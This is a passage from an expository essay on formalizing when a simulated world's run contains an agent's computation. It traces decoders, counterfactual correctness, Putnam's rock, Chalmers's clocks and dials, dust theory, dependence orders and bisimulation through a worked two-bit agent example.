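# Finding an agent's computation inside the run of a simulated world

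## What it means for a world program to run an agent

One program can run inside another. *How to formalize the notion that a computation implicitly contains another one?* (2022) gives the example of an emulator on a modern laptop, which can play the original *Tetris* by stepping through the memory states of the Elektronika 60, the Soviet computer that first ran the game. Similarly, a program that simulates a whole world containing a computer or a thinking creature appears to carry out that computer's or creature's steps as part of computing the world. This relation is easy to recognise in such cases but has proved very hard to define. It matters in the philosophy of mind because a simulated brain's experiences, if it has any, may depend on which computations the simulation carries out, and in the theory of ideal reasoning because a reasoner that is part of the world has to locate itself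 in its own model of that world.

### Worlds, runs and traces

A *world program*, w, computes the complete history of a possible world. For example, it might store a grid of black and white cells and, at every tick, recolour each cell by a fixed rule that depends on the neighbouring cells. The program's *run*, r, is the full sequence of the grid's states. A few lines of code can have an extremely long run, so w may be very simple while r contains many different things.

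An *agent*, for present purposes, is also a program. It has an internal state, takes in inputs and changes its state by a rule. Its *execution trace*, τ, is the sequence of internal states it passes through on given inputs. One very small agent will serve as the example throughout. Its state consists of two bits, which stand for the numbers 0 to 3. At each step it reads one input bit and adds it to the state modulo 4, so that adding 1 to 11 leads back to 00. If it starts at 00 and reads the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, its trace is

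00, 01, 10, 10, 11.

The state 10 occurs twice because the third input is 0.

### Measuring simplicity

Most attempts to define the relation use a measure of simplicity. The standard one is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

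K(x) depends on the machine that runs the program. The usual choice is a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine from a description of it. Switching between two universal machines changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of the code that lets one imitate the other. This result, the invariance theorem, gives the measure some claim to objectivity, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that the constant is not harmless. For two fixed machines, the difference per bit vanishes as the string grows, but for a fixed string, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. The trace of the two-bit agent is ten bits long, so its K value reflects the choice of machine at least as much as anything about the trace.

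The *universal prior* turns simplicity into probability by giving a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. One can picture it as feeding a universal machine with coin flips: the chance that the first n flips spell out a particular n-bit program is exactly 2^−n, and a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. The weight of a string x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with these weights. After observing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Programs whose output contradicts the observations drop out, and the simplest of the survivors dominate the forecast.

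### Reasoners outside their worlds

No world program can have Solomonoff's predictor anywhere in its run, because the predictor learns every computable sequence in the limit and no computable predictor can do that. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of inductive logic. Suppose a computable predictor did converge on every computable sequence. We could then compute its forecast at each step and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This would generate a computable sequence on which the predictor never converges, contradicting the assumption.

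AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, adds actions and rewards to this scheme and inherits the difficulty. AIXI weighs each environment program q by 2^−ℓ(q) and keeps those that satisfy

U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ,

where U is the universal machine, the a's are the agent's actions, and the o's and r's are the observations and rewards it gets back. The actions enter q as arguments from outside. Nothing in q has to compute them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason and compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on. Emmy consists of the same stuff as everything around her, is smaller than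 her world, and has no clean boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave.

Any real agent is in Emmy's position. Its world computes it, and a hypothesis about that world is incomplete until it also specifies which part of the world is the agent. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) called the problem of learning about such a world *naturalized induction* and argued that every hypothesis about a physical world must be paired with a *bridge hypothesis*, which links physical states to the reasoner's own data. Bensinger's imaginary reasoner, Cai, believes it is one tile in a three-by-three grid and sees a series of colours. It can explain the colours by complicated physics with a simple link from tiles to colours, or by simpler physics with an irregular link. Bensinger noted that if the link can be arbitrarily complicated, one can defend the view that the universe is a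 single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some part of a complex experience.

### What Soares could not define

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the gap most clearly. Solomonoff had formalized prediction by an agent outside its environment, and Soares tried to do the same for naturalized induction, in which the agent is part of the world it predicts. Solomonoff's problem has three ingredients: a set of possible environments (all Turing machines), a way to score predictions (logarithmic loss), and a distribution over the environments (the universal prior). Soares could not supply any of the three for an agent inside its world. Scoring an algorithm against all Turing machines would be odd, since almost none of them contain it. The natural candidate is the set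 of machines that "embed" the algorithm, but Soares reported only that intuitions about what it means for a Turing machine to embed an algorithm had been difficult to formalize.

Making Solomonoff's predictor computable by limiting the programs it considers does not help. Soares imagined an inductor that considers only programs that are shorter than some length l and take at most t steps between observations. Running all of these programs takes the inductor more than t steps per turn, so any world that computes the inductor also takes more than t steps per turn. Such worlds are outside the class the inductor considers, so it assigns probability zero to its own existence.

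In Soares's *Heating Up game*, an agent's location matters for action too. An agent faces a box of ten prizes, and its reward is the number of prizes it gets. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but to find X the agent must reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute and very hard to invert. The box also has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In Hutter's framework, an environment receives only the agent's actions, so it cannot distinguish between two agents that both choose X, even if one stayed cool while finding X and the other overheated. Scoring them correctly requires finding each agent's computation in the physics of the world and measuring how much heat it gives off.

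Later theorists have removed the self-exclusion, at least for idealised agents. Their main tool is the *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build agents whose hypotheses are whole "universes" with the agent inside, and proves that the true universe is among them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses an optimal predictor whose own forecasts can be used to build further hypotheses in its class. These agents still have unlimited computing power. The universes of Meulemans and colleagues also generate a history of actions and percepts in which the positions of the agent's actions are already specified, so nobody has to search a run for the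 agent. Their theory is therefore a good answer to the zero-probability problem but makes little progress beyond Soares on the question about embedding. Other theorists have addressed that question directly, including Orseau and Ring (2012) and Kosoy and Appel (2021), whose *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* includes a rule for determining which computations a physical universe executes.

### The test

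The obvious way to make "embed" precise is to look for the agent's trace in the world's run. Call a rule that takes part of a run and returns states of the agent's program a *decoder*, D, and call the information that fixes where in the run to read an *address*, a. Then w runs the agent if some permitted decoder and some address satisfy

D(r[a]) = τ,

where r[a] is the part of the run at that address. When the equation holds, the decoder and the address give a *match*.

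Suppose two neighbouring cells in a grid world are white-white at tick 100, white-black at tick 200, black-white at ticks 300 and 400, and black-black at tick 500. The address lists the two cells and the five ticks. The decoder reads white as 0 and black as 1, which gives the sequence 00, 01, 10, 10, 11. If the cells also change in response to something in the grid that serves as the inputs, few people would deny that this world runs the two-bit agent.

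The test requires the trace because different computations can produce the same output. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one by one gives the same answer as a program that evaluates n(n+1)/2. Similarly, if the two-bit agent's final state counts as its output, a world could store the four input bits and look up the final state in a table with sixteen entries, one for each possible series of four bits. The final state would always be right, but the states in between would never need to occur. Conversely, a program with no input or output might still simulate another program, an objection that *When Does One Program Embed Another?* (2016) raises to definitions borrowed from complexity theory.

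For some purposes, only an agent's outputs matter. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an agent that treats the physical universe as a program containing the agent's own code, S, and chooses its output by how it affects that program's execution. A different subroutine, S′, that always returns the same output as S matters just as much to this choice, however it computes that output. Someone who wants to know whether a simulated brain thinks the same thoughts as the original has more reason to care about the steps of the computation.

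### Three choices

The test is incomplete until we specify which decoders are allowed, how the steps must line up, and whether to require *counterfactual correctness*, meaning that the decoded states would also have been right if the inputs or the starting state had been different.

**Permitted decoders.** If a test for whether a world program runs an agent permits any decoder, almost any world program passes, as several authors showed from 1988 on. The 2016 post first proposes that a computable function must send each bit of the agent's history to a place in the world's history where the same bit stands. This condition is trivial to meet, because the function can compute the agent's whole history by itself and then point to any 0 or 1 in the world's history. Requiring literal copies of the agent's bits would be too strict, however. If a world program simulates physics, and a transistor computer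 in that world runs the agent, each of the agent's bits corresponds to an electrical charge spread over many of the simulation's bits, and the decoder needs nontrivial computation to read it. *Defining causal isomorphism*, an online discussion of when two programs could contain the same consciousness, meets both problems. A point-by-point match seems too strict, while allowing any invertible map admits a program that stores an initial state and then merely counts.

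**Lining up the steps.** The grid world above takes a hundred ticks for each step of the agent, but that is no reason to deny that it runs the agent. It is less clear whether a world runs the agent if it computes the agent's third state before its second, or does half of a step in one place and half in another. Even the repeated 10 in the example trace can be read in two ways. If a pair of cells stays black-white while the agent reads a 0, that could count as two states at two times or as one state that lasted. *When Does One Program Embed Another?* favours the second reading for bits that a computation leaves untouched, because giving every moment its own counterpart would require more causal structure than the world needs to have.

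**Counterfactual correctness.** Suppose a world contains only a counter that goes from 0 to 4. A *lookup-table decoder* lists the agent state that each world state stands for. The table below compares the decoder's output with the agent's true states on two series of inputs.

| Counter | Decoder's output | Agent on 1, 1, 0, 1 | Agent on 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
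| 2 | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The match is perfect on the actual inputs. But if the second input had been 0, the counter would have continued as before, and the decoder would have been wrong from the third state onward. Requiring counterfactual correctness rules out this match. The 2016 post imposes such a requirement through interventions. If a bit in the agent's history and its counterpart in the world are both changed, the agent and the world must still correspond from that point on.

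The requirement has problems of its own. The same post describes a world that runs the agent faithfully but stops as soon as it detects interference. Intuitively that world does run the agent, since nobody interferes, but it fails the intervention test. The post's "causality soup", a program that computes every Boolean expression in turn and builds larger ones out of smaller ones, passes the test for every program. It is also unclear what "different inputs" could mean for a deterministic world program that takes no input. Such a program has exactly one run, in which the two-bit agent reads only 1, 1, 0, 1. To ask about 1, 0, 0, 1, one has to alter the world partway through or swap it for a similar one, and the program does not determine which alteration is right. Soares met the same problem in asking what would happen if the part of a deterministic world labelled "agent" gave a different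 output from the one it actually gives.

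## Unrestricted decoders find any computation almost anywhere, 1988 to 1996

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realizes every finite automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for moving between them, like the two-bit agent. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right organization of inner states, whatever those states consist of. If having the right organization means running the right automaton, and a rock runs every automaton, then either rocks have minds or functionalism is false. Putnam concluded that functionalism is false. For the test D(r[a]) = τ, the proof implies only that a match means almost nothing if any decoder is allowed.

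### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes the core of the proof and explains it in detail. The proof starts from a physical assumption, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, that an ordinary system is in a different total state at every moment. Putnam reasoned that every such system receives electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock. A rock at 12:01 therefore differs, if only slightly, from the same rock at 12:00.

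Putnam then takes the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. The total states that the rock passes through in the first minute form a region s₁, those of the second minute form s₂, and so on up to s₇. The regions do not overlap, because no total state recurs. His example automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and has to go through ABABABA. He defines a as the physical state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b as the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock therefore goes through abababa, which matches the automaton's sequence when a is mapped to A and b to B. The same method works for any other non-repeating object and any other automaton without inputs.

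Putnam also wanted being in state a to *cause* the rock's transition to b. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in a at some time, and the conditions at its boundary, could work out its exact total state. The being could then use the later boundary conditions and the laws of nature to work out everything the rock did next.

Some critics object that a state like "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is unnatural. Chalmers did not pursue this objection because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Proposals from the late 1990s to penalize long decoders are attempts to draw such a distinction. Chalmers rejected the separate complaint that Putnam's states change their meaning over time. The regions are fixed sets of total states, and Putnam uses the clock times only to pick them out.

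The lookup table that matched a counter to the two-bit agent earlier uses the same recipe, and any five distinct world states could replace the counter's values. The table has five two-bit entries, so it is ten bits long, the same length as the trace. With different entries, it can map the same five world states to any of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five agent states. The agent itself could produce only 64 of these, from its four possible starting states and the sixteen possible series of four inputs. The other 960 break the agent's rule for adding, but a table can produce them just as easily.

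A table can give only one answer for each world state, so it exists exactly when the world is never in the same state at two moments when the agent's states differ. A world that alternated between two states would allow only sixteen sequences of agent states, and the example trace is not one of them. Putnam therefore needs to assume that states do not repeat. This is easier to accept for world programs than for rocks, because a deterministic program that returned to an earlier complete state would repeat everything it had done since. All the complete states in a run are therefore distinct until the run begins to loop.

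### Searle's wall

John Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) reached a similar conclusion without a construction like Putnam's. Searle suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. He relied on the textbook definition of computation, which he read as requiring only that someone can treat an object's states as 0s and 1s.

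Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the universal result. He said a more realistic definition would include causal relations among program states and require that people can program and control the machine. But he did not think this would make the claim that the brain is a digital computer defensible. In his view, an observer always assigns computational states to an object from outside, whereas hearts pump blood regardless of any observer.

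This deeper argument does not depend on free decoders, so restricting decoders cannot answer it. Chalmers answered that computation depends on the observer only in a weak sense. A computer can run two programs at once, and an observer can choose which to describe. But once the observer has chosen an automaton, whether the object implements it is an objective question, and the wall almost certainly does not implement WordStar. I find this reply convincing as long as implementation is well defined, which is the difficult part.

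### Chalmers's counterfactual requirement

According to Chalmers's *On Implementing a Computation* (1994), an object implements a computation when its states cause one another in the pattern set by the computation's formal rules. Putnam's proof requires only a mapping under which each state that occurs in the period is followed by the right next state. The view that such a mapping is enough is called the simple mapping account. *Computation in Context* (2024) says this account fits a wide range of computational models, but that most philosophers consider it untenable.

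Chalmers's main objection is that the transitions have to be lawful. If the rock *were* in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it would have to move to a state that maps to B. Putnam's rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it actually makes. If something had jolted it at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state outside all seven regions. Putnam's omniscient being can predict the next state only if it knows the boundary conditions throughout the next minute. Chalmers considered this illegitimate, because fixing those conditions in advance excludes the disturbances that a reliable transition has to survive.

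The rock also lacks the transitions that the automaton could make but does not make during the run. An automaton might alternate between A and B but also have rules that lead from C to D and from D to E, and nothing in Putnam's construction corresponds to C. The two-bit agent has eight rules, one for each combination of a state and an input bit, but its trace on 1, 1, 0, 1 uses only four. The ten-bit table would be the same whatever the agent did on reading a 0 in state 00, or on reading either bit in state 11.

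Chalmers, who credits the observation to Joseph O'Rourke, concluded that Putnam had matched only one trace of the automaton, not the automaton itself. The test D(r[a]) = τ also requires only a trace, so excluding the rock on Chalmers's grounds would require adding counterfactual correctness as a condition.

Putnam had replied to a related charge in the body of his book. He argued that counterfactuals depend on a ranking of possible worlds by their similarity to ours, and that this ranking is vaguer than the notion the counterfactuals are supposed to explain. Chalmers's version needs no such ranking, because it requires the transition to occur in all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in the relevant state, much as the law of gravity holds for any two masses.

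Tim Maudlin (1989) raised a more serious objection. Suppose that part of a system is idle during some experience, and someone blocks a connection there that would have mattered only if things had gone differently. This changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to believe that it changes the experience. Bishop also opposes the requirement in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers. Chalmers left Maudlin's argument for separate treatment, but maintained that what a system would have done in other circumstances is part of its computational organization. He noted that a videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person without being a cognitive system. Maudlin's objection gives a reason to doubt that experience depends on computation, but anyone who wants to keep the bare trace test would still need some other reason to exclude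 the rock.

### Clocks, dials and records of inputs

Chalmers then showed that his requirement is easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whichever of its many states someone puts it. He proved that any such object implements every automaton without inputs, including its unexhibited transitions.

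Consider a variant of the two-bit agent that takes no input and adds 2 at every step. If it starts at 00, it alternates between 00 and 10 and never reaches 01 or 11, although its rule covers them. The decoder reads the clock and the dial together:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | 00 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| Dial at 2 | 01 | 11 | 01 | 11 |

On the actual run, the dial stays at 1 and the clock moves the object along the top row. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have moved along the bottom row, again following the rule. For other automata, the decoder assigns the first row to the actual starting state and its successors, then keeps adding rows for states that have not yet appeared until every state has. Nothing guarantees what follows the last column, so Chalmers assumed a clock with infinitely many states.

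Clocks and dials are not rare, and Chalmers suggested that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial. Putnam's result therefore still holds, in slightly weaker form, for automata without inputs. Chalmers thought the problem lay in the automata themselves, because an automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed path until it enters a cycle, which is far too little structure to specify a mind.

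Inputs defeat the clock and dial because the clock advances in the same way whatever the inputs are. The counter in the previous section failed for this reason when the second input changed from 1 to 0. But there is another simple part that restores the match. An *input memory* goes into a distinct state for every possible sequence of inputs. A notebook in which someone writes down each input bit would do. If the two-bit agent starts at 00 and reads up to four bits, the notebook can be in 31 states, and the decoder needs an entry for each:

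| Bits read | Possible histories | Examples of entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | blank → 00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 → 00, 1 → 01 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 → 01, 11 → 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 → 01, 110 → 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 1001 → 10, 1101 → 11 |

At two bits per entry, the table is 62 bits long. It gives the right state at every step for all sixteen series of inputs, so unlike the ten-bit table it is counterfactually correct, even though the notebook does no adding. A machine with four states and a one-bit input has 4⁸ = 65,536 possible rules, and a notebook with a dial implements every one of them under a suitable table. The only gap is at the end, since a notebook with room for four bits has no proper successor state for a fifth. Chalmers was unsure whether this disqualifies a finite record, and asked whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off.

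For n input bits the table needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 entries, which is about two million for twenty bits. But an unrestricted decoder can instead count the 1s in the notebook and take the remainder after division by 4, which works for inputs of any length. This decoder is short, and it is in effect the agent's own program applied to a list of inputs. From 2011, theorists proposed limits on how much the decoder may compute, to address cases like this.

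Outputs constrain the match only slightly more. Putnam had conceded that an object can implement an automaton with inputs and outputs only if its own outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. He argued that this is also sufficient, which would reduce functionalism to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers showed that this argument fails in general but works for objects that have a dial and a record of their inputs. In his example, a machine that always outputs zero would, with these two additions, implement a machine that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero either way. Similarly, any two people who behave alike would be mentally alike if each carried a video camera and a dial.

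Chalmers gave a second route to behaviourism, which Putnam had not mentioned. By a standard theorem, any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has this behaviour. If any structure beyond the simpler automaton is irrelevant to the mind, then any two systems with the same behaviour have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to hold that the extra structure matters to the mind or stop describing minds as finite automata.

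### States with separate parts

Chalmers replaced the finite automaton, whose states have no internal structure, with the *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA, whose states are lists of components. A rule for each component gives its next value from the current components and the inputs. To implement a CSA, an object must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the regions together must make the right transition from every combination of their states.

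In the two-bit agent's CSA, the low bit flips whenever the input is 1, and the high bit flips whenever the input and the low bit are both 1. An object that implements this CSA needs a separate region for each bit, and the decoder may look only at that region to find the bit's value.

This rules out the single notebook, from which the decoder reads both bits. Two notebooks also fail, even if both record every input. Suppose the high-bit notebook is in the state it would have after the inputs 1, 1, and the low-bit notebook is in the state it would have after 1, 0. Under the old table, the decoder reads a 1 from each, so the agent's state is 11 and an input of 1 should lead to 00. But after that input the high-bit notebook contains 1, 1, 1, from which the decoder still reads a 1. No other table helps, because the next high bit has to depend on the current low bit, and the high-bit notebook receives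 no information about the low-bit notebook.

A trivial match is still possible if each part records the contents of all the parts at every step. Every new state then determines the whole previous state, so a table can assign the right value to each component. But with two parts, each record at least doubles in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is more than 10³⁰ times its original length. Chalmers calculated a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for three parts and concluded that no realistic physical system could work like this. He still thought a good definition should exclude such systems. He suggested requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or some condition of causal relevance, but did not work out either.

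The physical limit is a reasonable defence for questions about rocks and brains, but a much weaker one for world programs. A few lines of code can join two strings, append an input and store the result twice, and a mathematically defined run can have states of any size. Such a program only copies data, yet given suitable starting states and inputs, it would meet Chalmers's conditions for every two-part CSA.

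Requiring a distinct region for each component may also exclude too much. In a computer with virtual memory, a variable's value can move to a different place in memory while the program runs, and Chalmers accepted that such cases call for a more flexible condition. Matches scattered over space raise the same difficulty, which theorists have discussed since 1994. But Chalmers also showed that dropping the condition entirely would let the single notebook implement the CSA. If a component's value may depend on the state of the whole object, then "the low bit is 1" can stand for every notebook entry that decodes to 01 or 11, and "the high bit is 1" for every entry that decodes to 10 or 11.

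Other critics doubt that CSAs are the right objects to look for. Brown argues in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation* that they do not represent algorithms clearly and are too powerful, since a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. For example, a CSA could read all four of the agent's input bits at once and go straight to the final state. Chalmers's framework allows rules under which each component depends on only a few others, as in a grid world, but the definition of a CSA does not require them. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to avoid universal implementation are still consistent with a weaker version of it. Scheutz went further in 1998 and held that no account based on correlating physical states with abstract states is tenable.

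### Interventions on neural networks

Researchers can change any value inside a neural network and observe the effect, so neural networks provide a practical test of whether interventions block trivial matches. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop Chalmers's idea for this setting. They say that a network implements an algorithm if, after a permitted translation of the network's internal values, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm matches any network if every reversible translation of a layer's values is permitted and five assumptions hold. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable; that different inputs produce different values in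 every layer; that every layer has some setting that leads to each possible output; that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer; and that the network solves the task. The theorem covers interventions that insert values from runs on other inputs. The second assumption in effect makes every layer an input memory. For combinations of values that arise only under intervention, the proof uses an unused setting of the layer that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Such a setting is always available because uncountably many settings lead to each output and the runs use only countably many.

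Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations and measured how often the network's output agreed with the algorithm's after an intervention. Agreement reached 100% for language models with random weights on a task that involved identifying who receives an object in a sentence. It exceeded 80% for small random networks that had to judge whether two pairs of objects were of the same type (matched or mismatched), although one of the three algorithms tested on this task stayed near 50%, apparently because the translation had too little capacity. In the language task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training, so checking new cases can expose some of these matches as spurious. Allowing only linear translations does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-dimensional part of a language model's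 internal state that seemed to control the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Deleting it reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which is strong evidence that the model does not rely on it to add.

### The freedom of the decoder

The condition for a ten-bit table to exist has a counterpart for counterfactually correct matches. Let W(h) be the world's state after the input history h, and let A(h) be the agent's state after the same history. An unrestricted decoder that is right for every history exists exactly when

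A(h) ≠ A(h′) implies W(h) ≠ W(h′)

for all histories h and h′. If the condition holds, the decoder can send each W(h) to A(h) without contradiction. If it fails, some world state would have to stand for two agent states at once.

Counterfactual correctness requires only that certain input histories leave the world in different states. A circuit that adds its inputs modulo 4 meets this condition, and so does a notebook that records them. The circuit does the adding and the decoder only reads the result, whereas with the notebook the decoder does all the adding. The condition excludes the rock and the counter, which don't keep the needed information about the inputs, but it cannot distinguish the notebook from the circuit.

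The problem therefore comes from leaving the decoder unrestricted. The proofs alone do not establish that rocks think or that computation depends only on the observer, because both conclusions also require that no principled restriction on decoders is available. Chalmers's use of separate regions is one such restriction. It limits where the decoder may look for each component but not how it may interpret what it finds there, so a world that only copies its own records can still pass.

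## Matches whose steps are reordered in time or scattered in space, from 1994

Putnam's decoder takes the rock's states in the order in which they occur. Greg Egan dropped this constraint in *Permutation City* (1994), a science-fiction novel in which people live on as computer simulations called Copies. One character, Paul Durham, has a computer skip ten seconds ahead in a Copy's simulation and then produce the missing states in reverse order, yet the Copy experiences time running forwards. Durham concludes that the arrangement of the states in time and space makes no difference to the mind, so no computer needs to arrange them. According to this *dust theory*, events scattered through the universe like dust already contain every possible mind, because some selection of them, taken in some order, matches that mind's states.

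In *The Dust Theory*, a list of answers to readers' questions, Egan concedes that Durham's jump is almost certainly impossible, because computing a simulated brain's state ten seconds ahead requires going through thousands of intermediate states. The computer could first go through these in an obscure encoding, but then its run would also contain them in the normal order. Egan also agrees that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's initial state determines its final state, including its memories, whatever happens in between.

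In the test D(r[a]) = τ, dust theory removes every limit on the address, so even a simple decoder can't rule out spurious matches. Suppose a grid world contains each of the patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11 once, in the same colour code as before. If the address may return to the same place, it can pick out any trace of the two-bit agent. The address then uses two bits for each two-bit state, so it is the trace written in another notation.

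### Why some reordering has to count

Requiring the agent's successive states to appear at successive ticks in the same place would exclude reordered or scattered matches, but it would also exclude most of the ways real computers run programs. An operating system switches between programs, so thousands of ticks may separate two steps of the same program. A simulation that updates a grid cell by cell updates some parts of the agent before others. Parallel processors may compute two regions at different speeds, and an agent that walks across a simulated landscape changes which cells it occupies.

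The steps can line up in at least four ways, from strict to loose. Each depends on when the world computes a value, since a decoder can read a stored value at any later time.

| Alignment | Condition on the world |
|---|---|
| Lockstep | It computes one agent step per tick, in order |
| Lockstep with pauses | It finishes each step before starting the next, with any delay |
| Dependence order | It computes each value after the values on which it depends |
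| Free permutation | None |

Engineers who verify hardware and software routinely allow the abstract version of a machine to pause while the detailed version keeps running. They use a refinement mapping, which sends the states and steps of the detailed machine to those of the abstract one (Abadi and Lamport, *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, 1988). A processor may need several steps to carry out a single instruction, and the abstract state repeats during those steps. The usual convention is that adding or removing such repetitions makes no difference. This is a problem for the two-bit agent, because it makes the trace 00, 01, 10, 10, 11 equivalent to 00, 01, 10, 11, which the agent produces on the inputs 1, 1, 1. To distinguish the two, we have to include the inputs read so far in the agent's state.

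### Partial orders

Dependence order needs a definition of when one event depends on another. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defined a relation for computers that communicate by messages. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if both belong to the same process and *a* comes first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The relation is a partial order because it does not order concurrent events. Different clocks can extend it to different complete orders, and nothing in the system makes any one of them correct.

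Mazurkiewicz (1977), in *Concurrent Program Schemes and their Interpretations*, had reached a similar idea through strings of symbols. One first specifies which pairs of actions are independent. Two strings are then equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions can turn one into the other, and a *Mazurkiewicz trace* is a class of equivalent strings. (It is not the same thing as an execution trace.) A short program from Mikulski (2023) shows how this works:

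| Label | Action |
|---|---|
| a | x = x + 1 |
| b | y = y + 3 |
| c | z = 2x |
| d | y = y + z |
| a | x = x + 1 |

Actions that share no variable are independent, so a can trade places with b or d, and b with c. These swaps produce seven of the 60 distinct orders of the five actions. If x starts at 0, all seven leave z at 2. Moving the last action in front of c would leave z at 4.

In the two-bit agent, L₁ to L₄ can stand for the four computations of the low bit and H₁ to H₄ for those of the high bit. The arrows show which earlier bits each computation needs:

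```
L1 → L2 → L3 → L4
   ↘    ↘    ↘
H1 → H2 → H3 → H4
```

The eight computations have 40,320 possible orders, of which 42 respect the arrows. For example, a world could compute all four low bits, store them, and then compute the four high bits. But if we treat each two-bit state as a single unit, the graph is a chain with only one permitted order.

The permitted orders also depend on the world's memory. If the world has only one cell for each bit, L₂ overwrites the value that H₂ needs, so H₂ has to come first. Applying this to every step leaves only the order H₁, L₁, H₂, L₂ and so on. The other 41 orders are possible only if the world keeps old values.

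| What the world does | Lockstep | With pauses | Dependence order | Free permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the five states at successive ticks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computes them a hundred ticks apart | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computes all the low bits, then all the high bits | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starts at 11 and subtracts the inputs in reverse | No | No | No | Yes |

The last world goes through the states 11, 10, 10, 01, 00. Its neighbouring states are causally linked, but the links run backwards, from the agent's later states to its earlier ones. Of the four alignments, dependence order is the loosest one that excludes this world.

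### Simulation and bisimulation

Partial orders constrain when things happen. Computer scientists use a separate tool, simulation, to check that two systems with different data make corresponding moves. *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces a handwritten memo from 1970 in which Robin Milner observed that programmers often store data in an efficient but unnatural form while thinking about it in a natural one. For instance, a program might store text as arrays of characters while its author thinks of it as strings. Milner wanted to define precisely how the real program simulates the unwritten, ideal program that uses the natural form. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner 1971) treats two programs as equivalent if they simulate each other, and each class of equivalent programs approximates an algorithm.

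Sangiorgi's *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (2012) gives the modern definition, which uses a relation R between states. R is a *simulation* if, whenever P R Q and P can perform an action that leads to P′, Q can perform the same action and reach some Q′ with P′ R Q′. It is a *bisimulation* if the same holds with the roles of P and Q exchanged. Sangiorgi compares two vending machines. After taking a coin, the first lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while the second moves either to a state that offers only tea or to a state that offers only coffee. Both machines allow the sequences "coin, then tea" and "coin, then coffee", but they are not bisimilar, because the second may be unable to serve tea after taking the coin.

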